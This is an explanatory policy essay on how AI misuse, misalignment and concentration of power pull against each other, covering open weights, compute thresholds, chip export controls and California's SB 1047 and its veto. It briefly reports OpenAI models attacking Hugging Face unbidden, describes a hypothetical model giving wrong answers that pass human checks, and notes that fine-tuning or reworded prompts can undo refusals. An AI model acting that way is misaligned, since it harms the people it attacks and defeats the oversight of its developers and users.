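# Policy disputes in which AI misuse, misalignment and concentration of power pulled apart

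## Three AI risks and the policies that set them against each other

Governments that regulate advanced AI try to limit several dangers at once, and a measure against one can make another worse. Three dangers recur in the American and European disputes of 2022 to 2026. Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend, in ways they may fail to notice or stop. Concentration of power means a few firms, officials or states gaining control over advanced AI that others cannot check. For instance, a law that keeps a powerful model in its maker's hands makes the model harder for criminals to abuse but also shields the maker from some competition.

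### The three risks

The standard example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain how Google DeepMind classifies AI risks. Milder forms of such misuse already occur. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with expert nominees from over 30 countries, found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. It had less evidence on biological weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such weapons, but nobody knows how much the practical difficulty of laboratory work still hinders novices.

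As an example of misalignment, Shah and colleagues imagine a system that gives confident wrong answers that pass human checks, even though the system in some sense has the information that they are wrong. A less subtle case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI had not ordered the attack and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

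Concentration of power is harder to picture because it can happen without any single event to mark it. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) recounts one event that did mark it, Washington's decision in June 2026 to pull Fable 5, a model made by the American laboratory Anthropic. Users could reach the model only through services Anthropic controlled, so officials had to deal with only one company and had no other copies to track down. Shah and colleagues describe a similar danger, which they call structural risks. These are harms that arise among many people and organisations, and that changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system would not have prevented. They leave structural risks out of their plan because, they argue, a developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions.

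People who agree that concentration of power is bad may fear different parties. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that his main fear was an authoritarian government building stronger models than the United States and using them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Many of his critics fear unchecked power in the hands of American laboratories, including Anthropic, and therefore favor contrary policies.

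The risks can also be set against each other without a law. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. The intuition is that a system that reliably does what its operator wants will do so for a bad operator too. They think alignment could in principle avoid this, but they would not rely on it without good governance.

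### Weights, fine-tuning and training compute

Most of the disputes depend on a few technical facts. A current AI model is a network of simple units, and its weights (roughly synonymous with parameters) are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. To train the model, a developer runs it on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights wherever the output is wrong. A language model's examples consist of tokens (words or pieces of words), possibly trillions of them.

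Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas copying the weights costs next to nothing. The makers of closed models therefore guard the weights and let customers send the model requests over the internet. The makers of open-weight models, such as Meta with Llama 4 or the Chinese firm DeepSeek with R1, let anyone download, run and alter the weights. They may still withhold the training data and code, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source.

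Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to produce a derivative model. It takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. A law firm can fine-tune a model for legal drafting, and a community can adapt one to a language that was poorly represented in the original training data. The same procedure can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, pointed out that a hostile user can do this to an open model and then pass on the altered copy, which makes the original safeguards less effective. Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed, because users find wordings that get around a refusal and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service.

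Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that go into training a model. A good estimate needs only two figures:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Passing a token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission's guidelines on AI models, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the Commission's own figure. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives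 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

Lawmakers like to use training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), because a developer can work it out before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as the indicative threshold above which a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk and puts extra duties on its provider. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, so a model with freely downloadable weights was already over the higher threshold.

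The count is less reliable than it looks, though, because it depends on which parameters are included. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these the formula should include only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, does this for a model called Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The result is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25, which is thirty times higher and above the EU's threshold. Compute is also becoming a poorer guide to ability. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Developers can also use less compute through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

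### What governments can restrict

Governments have three handles on all this: the weights, the chips that do the arithmetic, and the computing power that cloud firms rent out.

Once a model's weights are published, hosting sites cannot delete the copies that people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. A rule against publishing a dangerous model therefore does little unless it is applied before release, but if applied in time it does lower the risk of misuse. (How much a given release adds to what closed models and search engines already make possible, its marginal risk, is a separate argument.) The rule also makes it harder for outsiders to study the model and compete with its maker. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts both among the benefits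 of openness, since more people can find and repair flaws and fewer depend on a handful of rich companies.

Defenders of openness can cite the attack on Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, a closed model, but the model's safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, and contained the attack. This is one incident, reported by a company whose business is hosting open models, but in it safeguards against misuse did hinder someone who was dealing with a misaligned system.

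Publishing a model's weights can both reduce and increase the risk from misalignment. Independent researchers can examine open weights more freely, and may catch faults that the maker missed. But the maker cannot make every user install a correction for a serious fault, or switch the model off. In *We have no plan for preventing loss of control*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor added that people will learn to get more out of published weights as techniques improve, so a model that is harmless at release may not stay harmless. NTIA asked in 2024 whether open weights help safety research more than they add misuse or control risks, and concluded that nobody could yet tell.

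An export ban on chips leaves a rival country's developers with less training compute and so, other things being equal, with weaker models. Amodei calls this the most direct way to stop an authoritarian government from overtaking the United States. He also expects it to reduce misuse, because fewer strong models would be beyond the reach of American law. The opposing worry is that a ban could encourage haste, since a government that thinks its rival is trying to hold it back has a strong reason to invest heavily in its own chips, and its developers have less reason to wait for safety tests. Shah and colleagues warn in general terms that competitive pressure could produce a race to the bottom on safety.

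Some evidence supports the first half of that worry. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman reports that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, and blames American controls for giving Chinese suppliers an opportunity. The figures are consistent with his account, but also with China wanting its own chip industry regardless of the controls. They don't show whether anyone tested a model less carefully as a result.

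The disputes over chip exports and open models both extend to rented computing. A firm that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to use one over a network, and a criminal who has downloaded an open model can run it on hired servers. A know-your-customer rule requires cloud firms to establish who their customers are, which would help officials notice both. The rule should work best on the cases that matter most, since NTIA observed that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres. But it would also give cloud firms and the government a register of who is computing and perhaps what for, which they could use to cut off customers they merely dislike. Foreign customers might also move to providers outside American reach, where nobody would be checking for misuse.

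### The parties and what they put first

Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, usually put misuse and misalignment first. Amodei is a partial exception, since he ranks both below the authoritarian threat. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies, otherwise fierce competitors, are both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Safety groups, meaning the researchers and campaigners who work on catastrophic risk, tend to share the laboratories' order of concerns but not their financial interests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a European think-tank paper, takes a mild version of the safety groups' position. It favours openness where someone can manage the risk and holds that without monitoring "even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety".

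Open-model companies such as Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face put concentration of power first. The chipmaker Nvidia and cloud firms such as Microsoft do the same on the question of open weights. All five companies signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which objects to leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". On exports, chipmakers and their allies also fear that customers abroad will build on Chinese hardware and never come back.

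National-security officials think first of rival states and misuse by those states' agents. Civil-liberties groups are more afraid of their own government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the greater present danger to be the harm that government restrictions on open models would do to innovation and liberty.

Most of these fears align with some company's financial interests. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of firms run their own models. Closed laboratories gain if regulators scrutinize open ones more closely, and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has said that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which large firms use safety rules to shut out small ones. *Cui Bono*, a commentary on the July letter, finds financial interests on both sides, since chip controls and action against distillation, two of the measures Amodei proposes,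 would also protect what Anthropic has spent on training. Amodei replies that he has never asked for a ban on open models, and that a ban on American firms using them would shield his company from competition without stopping any bad actor.

The parties' motives cannot settle any of these questions, because a claim that serves someone's interest may still be true. Interest also doesn't predict every position, since OpenAI, whose main products are closed, joined the letter within days. The points each side concedes against its own interest are more informative. Nvidia and its co-signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei concedes that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses.

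### The disputes in order

- **October 2022:** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- **January 2024:** The US Commerce Department proposes that cloud providers identify their foreign customers.
- **July 2024:** NTIA advises against restricting open weights for the time being.
- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force, with a partial exemption for open models.
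- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's bill on the safety of the largest models.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would extend chip controls to most of the world. The Trump administration abandons it in May.
- **April to August 2025:** The Trump administration halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then licenses them.
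- **December 2025:** President Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200. By July 2026 a few shipments have gone out under a 25% charge, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.
- **July 2026:** American companies and officials quarrel over Chinese open-weight models. In Congress, supporters of three chip bills move to put them into the annual defence bill, and Beijing objects, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports.
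- **Early December 2026:** Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the three bills needed, agrees to their inclusion, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has still to pass the defence bill itself.

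## SB 1047's duties and what they meant for open models

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Legislators rewrote it many times; LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended drafts from June to August alone. Much of the rewriting was for people who publish model weights or build on them. They feared that developers would have to answer for copies they could not control, which would make keeping the weights private the only safe course. They had good reason to fear this under the February text, and still had some reason under the August text.

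### What the final bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing power cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold. In June 2024, the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the compute needed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Meta's largest Llama 3 model was also below the compute threshold. The bill would therefore have created no duties for open models already in circulation, and the dispute was about future ones.

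Earlier drafts had no $100 million training-cost threshold, and they also covered models that matched the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model with less compute. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, Wiener changed this because he did not want to cover startups. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, complained that the law would now get weaker each year, since $100 million buys more training as computing gets cheaper.

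All the main duties concerned "critical harms", of which there were four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
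- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm and how it would test for that risk. It also had to cover later changes to the model and when the developer would shut it down. The public would get a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one.

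A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not use or release the model.

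The bill would have required companies to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year from January 2026. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance.

The attorney general would have enforced these duties through civil lawsuits. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those limits come to about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something.

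### Misuse and loss of control in the text

The weapons clause addresses misuse. The cyberattack clause mostly does too, although it would also cover a model that attacked on its own initiative. The clause on crimes by a model under limited oversight describes a loss of control, which is what people fear from misalignment. The shutdown duty also mainly addresses loss of control, because a company can stop one malicious customer by cancelling their account, without shutting down the whole model. The rule on internal use also matters more for misalignment, since a system with unintended aims could do damage inside the company before it had any customers.

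The February text of SB 1047 separated misuse by people from harm by the model itself more than the final text did. It barred a developer from starting training if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" might use the model's dangerous abilities to cause a critical harm. The matching test before release mentioned only individuals. The final text used a single test for both dangers.

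Less of the bill dealt with concentration of power. The February version required developers to publish uniform prices for access to their models and banned noncompetitive conduct in deciding who got access. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the August amendments removed these rules after complaints from startups as well as larger companies. CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups, survived, but it depended on funding the legislature had not yet approved.

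### Liability for derivative models

The February text defined a derivative model as any copy of a model, modified or not, or a combination of the model with other software. It excluded only entirely independently trained models. The original developer had to implement reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm, or from using the model to make a derivative that caused one. The original developer remained responsible no matter how much other people retrained the model.

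The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers could be liable for uses "over which they have no control", and argued that the user who intended the harm should be liable. Even thezvi thought the bill's biggest problem was its failure to limit developers' liability. Someone could use published weights to build what was essentially a new model, and the first developer might be fully liable for it.

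Legislators wrote three versions of the threshold at which responsibility for a model passes to whoever fine-tunes it. In the early June draft, a copy stopped being a derivative once its fine-tuning took more than 25% of the original training compute. Two weeks later they replaced the fraction with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In August they added that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million, a figure no agency could change. Replacing the fraction with a fixed amount makes little difference for a model that barely qualifies as covered, since 25% of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25. But for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the compute threshold falls from 25% of the original training compute to 3%.

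Before the amendments, Wiener answered the objection by saying that a developer would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. After the August amendments, Calvin could also say that "smaller fine-tuning runs will never produce obligations under the bill" for the people who carry them out. He also pointed to a new clause on causation. Under that clause, the original developer has not "materially enabled" the harm, and is not liable, if a criminal makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch.

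The compromise protected small fine-tuners better than it protected developers who released open models. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, so a criminal's version would stay far below the threshold and the original developer would remain responsible for it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which proposed the fixed threshold, doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after fine-tuning up to that threshold. It compared GPT-4's initial training, about 13 trillion tokens according to a leak, with the roughly 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning at which OpenAI's models begin to behave differently. The first figure is 65 million times the second. The committee responded by letting regulators revise the threshold from 2027, when they might know more about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

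Supporters defended keeping the original developer responsible for cheap alterations to its model. If any fine-tuning ended that responsibility, thezvi argued, there would in effect be no rules for open models, because their safeguards are so easy to undo.

### Two companies fine-tune an open model

Under SB 1047's final text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with published weights would take over responsibility from the original developer only if it spent more than $10 million on computing power for the fine-tuning and also passed a compute threshold. Spending $2 million would leave responsibility with the original developer, and so would spending $12 million if the fine-tuning fell below the compute threshold.

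Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, roughly estimated the price of 10^26 FLOP in 2024 at $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. At those prices, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost between $21 million and $33 million, so $12 million would not be enough to buy it.

| Fine-tuning run | Compute bought | Who would have been responsible |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million, 2024 prices | 1.8 to 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Probably the original developer |
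| $12 million, 2024 prices | 1.1 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | The original developer |
| $12 million, once 10^26 FLOP costs $40 million or less | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | The company that fine-tuned it |

In the last case, the fine-tuned version is a new covered model, so the company that made it counts as a developer and needs its own protocol, tests and audits. In the other two cases, the fine-tuning company has no duties under the bill, although other laws still apply to it.

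The first row includes "probably" because of what looks like a drafting mistake. The final text defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy that someone had altered with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, the $12 million copy is a derivative and the $2 million copy is too cheap to be one, so the duties about derivatives would not cover the cheap tampering that caused the most concern. Treating the cost as part of the threshold that the fine-tuning must not exceed avoids this result. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which is sympathetic to the bill, simply describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The legal blog Inside Global Tech instead interpreted the clause as covering only copies with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million of fine-tuning.

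Even on the literal reading, the original developer could not have ignored the $2 million copy. The developer's protocol had to address the risks of post-training modifications, including fine-tuning of any size, and a court might still have found that the original model materially enabled the harm.

### Shutting down other people's copies

The February text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers within the custody, control or possession of "a person". It did not specify which person. A developer that planned to publish its weights could read this as requiring the ability to stop copies on strangers' computers, which nobody can do. The developer needed the shutdown capability before it started training, so it could not have complied by solving the problem later.

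The early June draft limited the shutdown duty to machines held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models available under a standard, non-negotiated licence, as open models usually are. The Chamber of Commerce called the new exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then rewrote the definition to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control, and assured the open-source community that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". However, the definition still listed "a covered model" without that limit. The final text added it, so the developer had to be able to stop only its own training runs and the models and derivatives it controlled.

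The exception dealt with the objection, but it removed the bill's main protection against loss of control from the models that are hardest to stop. thezvi, who supported the bill, conceded that nobody could shut down a published model and that the exception undermined the rule's purpose. Incident reporting had the same gap, since a developer had to report on derivatives only if it controlled them.

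The rules for computing clusters offered a partial backstop. If a customer rented enough capacity to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to identify the customer and be able to shut down anything the customer was training or running. The rule applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would take at most twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. But running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and these duties did not apply to smaller customers. The bill's shutdown provisions therefore would not have covered a misaligned open model running on a few rented machines.

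### Certifying a model that others will alter

Under the February text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required it to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after later modification. A developer that made the determination avoided most of the other duties but had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

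The Chamber of Commerce argued that this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because they could not test a model without training it and could not train it without first determining that it was safe. That overstated the problem, since a developer that could not make the determination could still train under the full set of duties. Open models faced a more serious difficulty. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. With a closed model, the developer invites those experts, but once the weights are public, anyone can try for years, using techniques invented after the developer signs the certificate.

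In the April draft of *Senate Bill No. 1047*, the determination became an optional "limited duty exemption", and a developer that had made an honest mistake could report it within 30 days of finishing training. In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption because it made little sense to excuse some models entirely from a bill that treats very large models as inherently risky. The removal had a downside for developers because, as thezvi had pointed out, the exemption gave anyone whose model was plainly weaker than an existing harmless one an easy way out of the rules.

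The August amendments went further, turning the certification into a statement of compliance, dropping the perjury penalty, and letting developers record their tests before release instead of specifying them before training. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin explained that this was because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The officer who signed the statement still had to assess the critical harms that the model and its derivatives might reasonably cause, but no longer had to vouch that the model was harmless.

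### Was the duty of care a hidden ban?

Meta, the largest American publisher of open weights, thought the bill would be hard to fix with amendments. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times (2024) in August that Meta shared Wiener's goals but worried about open-source innovation, and that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

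The underlying argument is that a developer must take reasonable care to prevent its model and the model's derivatives from enabling a critical harm, but it cannot stop people from fine-tuning published weights, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards. On this argument, no amount of care makes publication safe, so a prudent company will not publish.

SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would still have allowed developers to release many models openly. Reasonable care means taking the precautions a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, and harm can still result after someone has taken them all. A developer could strip the safeguards from a copy of its own model, find that the copy gives no real help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, and publish the model. The bill's sponsors said in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could open-source any covered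 model after safety tests and a reasonable determination.

The argument that the bill would have banned open models is much stronger for a model that does become seriously dangerous when someone alters it. The final text prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A company with a closed model could reduce that risk with refusals, monitoring and cancelled accounts, but a company that published an identical model would lose the use of all three. The bill could thus have allowed the first company to sell access while forbidding the second to release its weights. This is a conditional ban, and whether it is a flaw depends on whether such weights ought to be public. A supporter could say that the law was working as intended, while an opponent could say that it would leave the most powerful models with the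 few companies able to sell access to them.

In practice, reasonable care before publishing would probably have meant attacking the model as a well-funded criminal would, comparing the result with what he could do without it, and keeping the weights private if the difference was large. The final text named four things for a court to consider: the quality of the safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None was conclusive, and several questions remained open:

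- **The benefits of openness.** The bill put no number on an unreasonable risk. The four considerations did not include what the public gains from open weights, such as independent research, though nothing prevented a court from taking it into account.
- **The standard of comparison.** If all the comparable developers kept their models closed, an open developer's precautions could look inferior however thorough its testing was.
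- **Other powerful models.** A criminal might have obtained the same help from a rival's open model. On the summary's account of causation, a judge would often ask whether he could have done the harm anyway, which favours the publisher. But the exception for publicly accessible information ignored information whose only other source was another covered model.
- **Later discoveries.** The February text had tied a developer's foresight to risks that other developers or official bodies had identified by the time of release. That passage disappeared along with the exemption. The final text required a yearly re-evaluation of safeguards, without explaining what a developer should do about weights it could not recall.

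The bill voided any contract term that shifted liability to users in exchange for access, so a company that published a model could not use its licence to make downloaders accept responsibility. It would have carried the legal risk for as long as people used the model, without the control over each user that a company has when it keeps its model closed. Some companies might have decided against publishing even if they expected to win in court.

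The sponsors' side had a good answer to part of this. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* pointed out that developers already have to take reasonable care under ordinary negligence law and may have to pay damages for foreseeable harm if they don't. A company afraid to publish because of that liability had reason to be afraid even without SB 1047. The bill added the work of tests, audits and published protocols, and it let the attorney general seek penalties on top of damages. It also added the outright prohibition on release, which could apply before anyone had been harmed.

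## The veto of SB 1047 and the laws that followed

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 by large margins despite opposition from Google, Meta and OpenAI, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law without the clauses that had most worried publishers of open models. Newsom did not mention open models in his message vetoing SB 1047, so it is not obvious how much they mattered to that decision.

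### The opponents

The three big companies feared the bill would hamper innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), and Meta also worried about its open models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener that the federal government should handle the matter and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, campaigned against the bill on behalf of startups.

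Three well-known computer scientists also opposed the bill. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning team, cared most about open models. He wrote after the veto, in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, that open models had come closer to "a major blow than many people realize". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the bill's premise because he considered AI's existential risks an illusion. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was worried about universities. She wrote in an article quoted by CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, that a kill switch would discourage students and researchers already at a "data and computation disadvantage compared to Big Tech". Li had also founded a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

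Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which build or host open software and models, objected more mildly. They supported the bill's goals and its public computing cluster but asked Wiener for changes. Their main complaint was that developers cannot guarantee how others will use a general-purpose tool. They also found the phrase "reasonable assurance" too vague. The August amendments removed it, but Mozilla was still not satisfied. It told Roll Call that the bill would probably have shut out everyone building on open source, from Meta to academics and nonprofits.

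Democrats in Congress may have been the opponents who mattered most to a Democratic governor. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued that nobody yet had standard tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm, and that the bill neglected existing problems such as deepfakes and discrimination (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August, eight California members of the House, including Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill. They saw "very little public safety benefit" in it, as Industry Insider's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported.

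The bill's campaigners answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that many leading laboratories had already promised the White House they would do this kind of testing. They added that the bill did not require developers to follow federal testing guidance, and that some guidance did exist, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in July. Their reply is a good answer to the charge that testing was impossible. It is weaker against Lofgren's broader point that the tests were immature, because a company can promise to test for a danger without having a reliable way to do it.

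### The supporters

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, backed the bill. In an August letter with two other professors, they called the bill the bare minimum for regulating the most powerful models. Bengio told reporters that companies were too caught up in competing for market share to deal with the risks on their own. "We simply can't let them grade their own homework and hope for the best," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). In September more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading laboratories, including some who worked for companies that had asked Newsom not to sign the bill, urged him to sign it.

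Anthropic gave the bill qualified support. After the August amendments, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", as TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature* reports. The company still found some parts "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, who owned a competing laboratory, xAI, and called it a tough decision.

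### The votes

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 members in favour of the bill and 16 against in the vote on 28 August. CalMatters (2024) reported the vote as 48 to 15, and Ghaffary (2024), writing for Bloomberg, as 41 to 9. Forty-one is a bare majority of the Assembly's 80 seats, so Ghaffary's figure may be a count from before every member had voted. Seven Democrats and nine Republicans opposed the bill, and two Republicans supported it.

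According to the bill's legislative history, the Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May and accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9 on 29 August. Opposition had grown even though the amendments made the bill milder. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The Senate's 30 votes would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short, and the Legislature let the veto stand.

### Would the bill have entrenched the largest companies?

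Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo made the concentration argument most fully. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) warned the Speaker of the Assembly that SB 1047 might end up "cementing into place the existing dominance of this field by large AI companies". Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Compliance costs favour incumbents, because a large company can spread them over more revenue.
2. Open models are the main check on incumbents, because they let other companies compete without training a large model themselves.
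3. The bill would make developers stop releasing their best models openly.

Wiener usually replied that the bill's cost thresholds spared most startups. That seems right, since a company that can afford a $100 million training run can afford an auditor. Lofgren and Eshoo answered that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulator to protect their own position. This is a real danger in any regulated industry with few firms. But they suggested instead finding ways for small firms to comply with the same requirements, which would bring more companies under the law and subject them to the compliance costs that were the original objection.

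The cost threshold does not protect a startup that depends on another company's model. Lofgren's August letter pointed out that smaller companies had advanced models only "because bigger companies have made them available". If Meta stopped publishing weights, a startup with five employees would lose its model even though the bill did not cover the startup. This dependence also makes open models a weak check on incumbents, because Meta is one of them and could stop publishing whenever that no longer suited its business, with or without a law.

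This depends on whether developers would have stopped releasing open models. Lofgren expected them to, because the original developer would be liable for other people's misuse. She added that no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could switch off at any time. That second worry was largely out of date when she wrote, since legislators had already narrowed the shutdown duty. Her worry about liability was better founded, at least for models that become seriously dangerous after cheap fine-tuning. Lofgren accepted that some open models might be dangerous enough to justify the bill's precautions, but she thought the evidence so far pointed the other way and cited NTIA's recent advice against restricting open weights.

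Lofgren and Eshoo also made a point that undercuts their own argument. They wrote that California's restrictions would not stop anyone from publishing a dangerous derivative in another state, and that Californians could download it from there. If so, the bill would have done little against misuse. But harmless open models could also have come from other states and would have kept competing with the incumbents, so the largest companies would not have become any more dominant. California would still have lost some of its industry, which also worried Lofgren and Eshoo.

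Supporters also replied that the companies that would supposedly benefit from the bill opposed it. This is strong evidence that large companies had not designed the bill to keep rivals out. It is weaker evidence that the bill would not have helped them, because a company may oppose a rule that hurts it even if the rule hurts its competitors more. Meta's opposition is what we would expect if the entrenchment argument were right, since the bill would have put Meta under pressure to stop publishing open models. The opposition of Google and OpenAI is better evidence against the argument, because both sold access to closed models and would have gained from the end of open ones, yet they evidently expected the bill to do them more harm than good.

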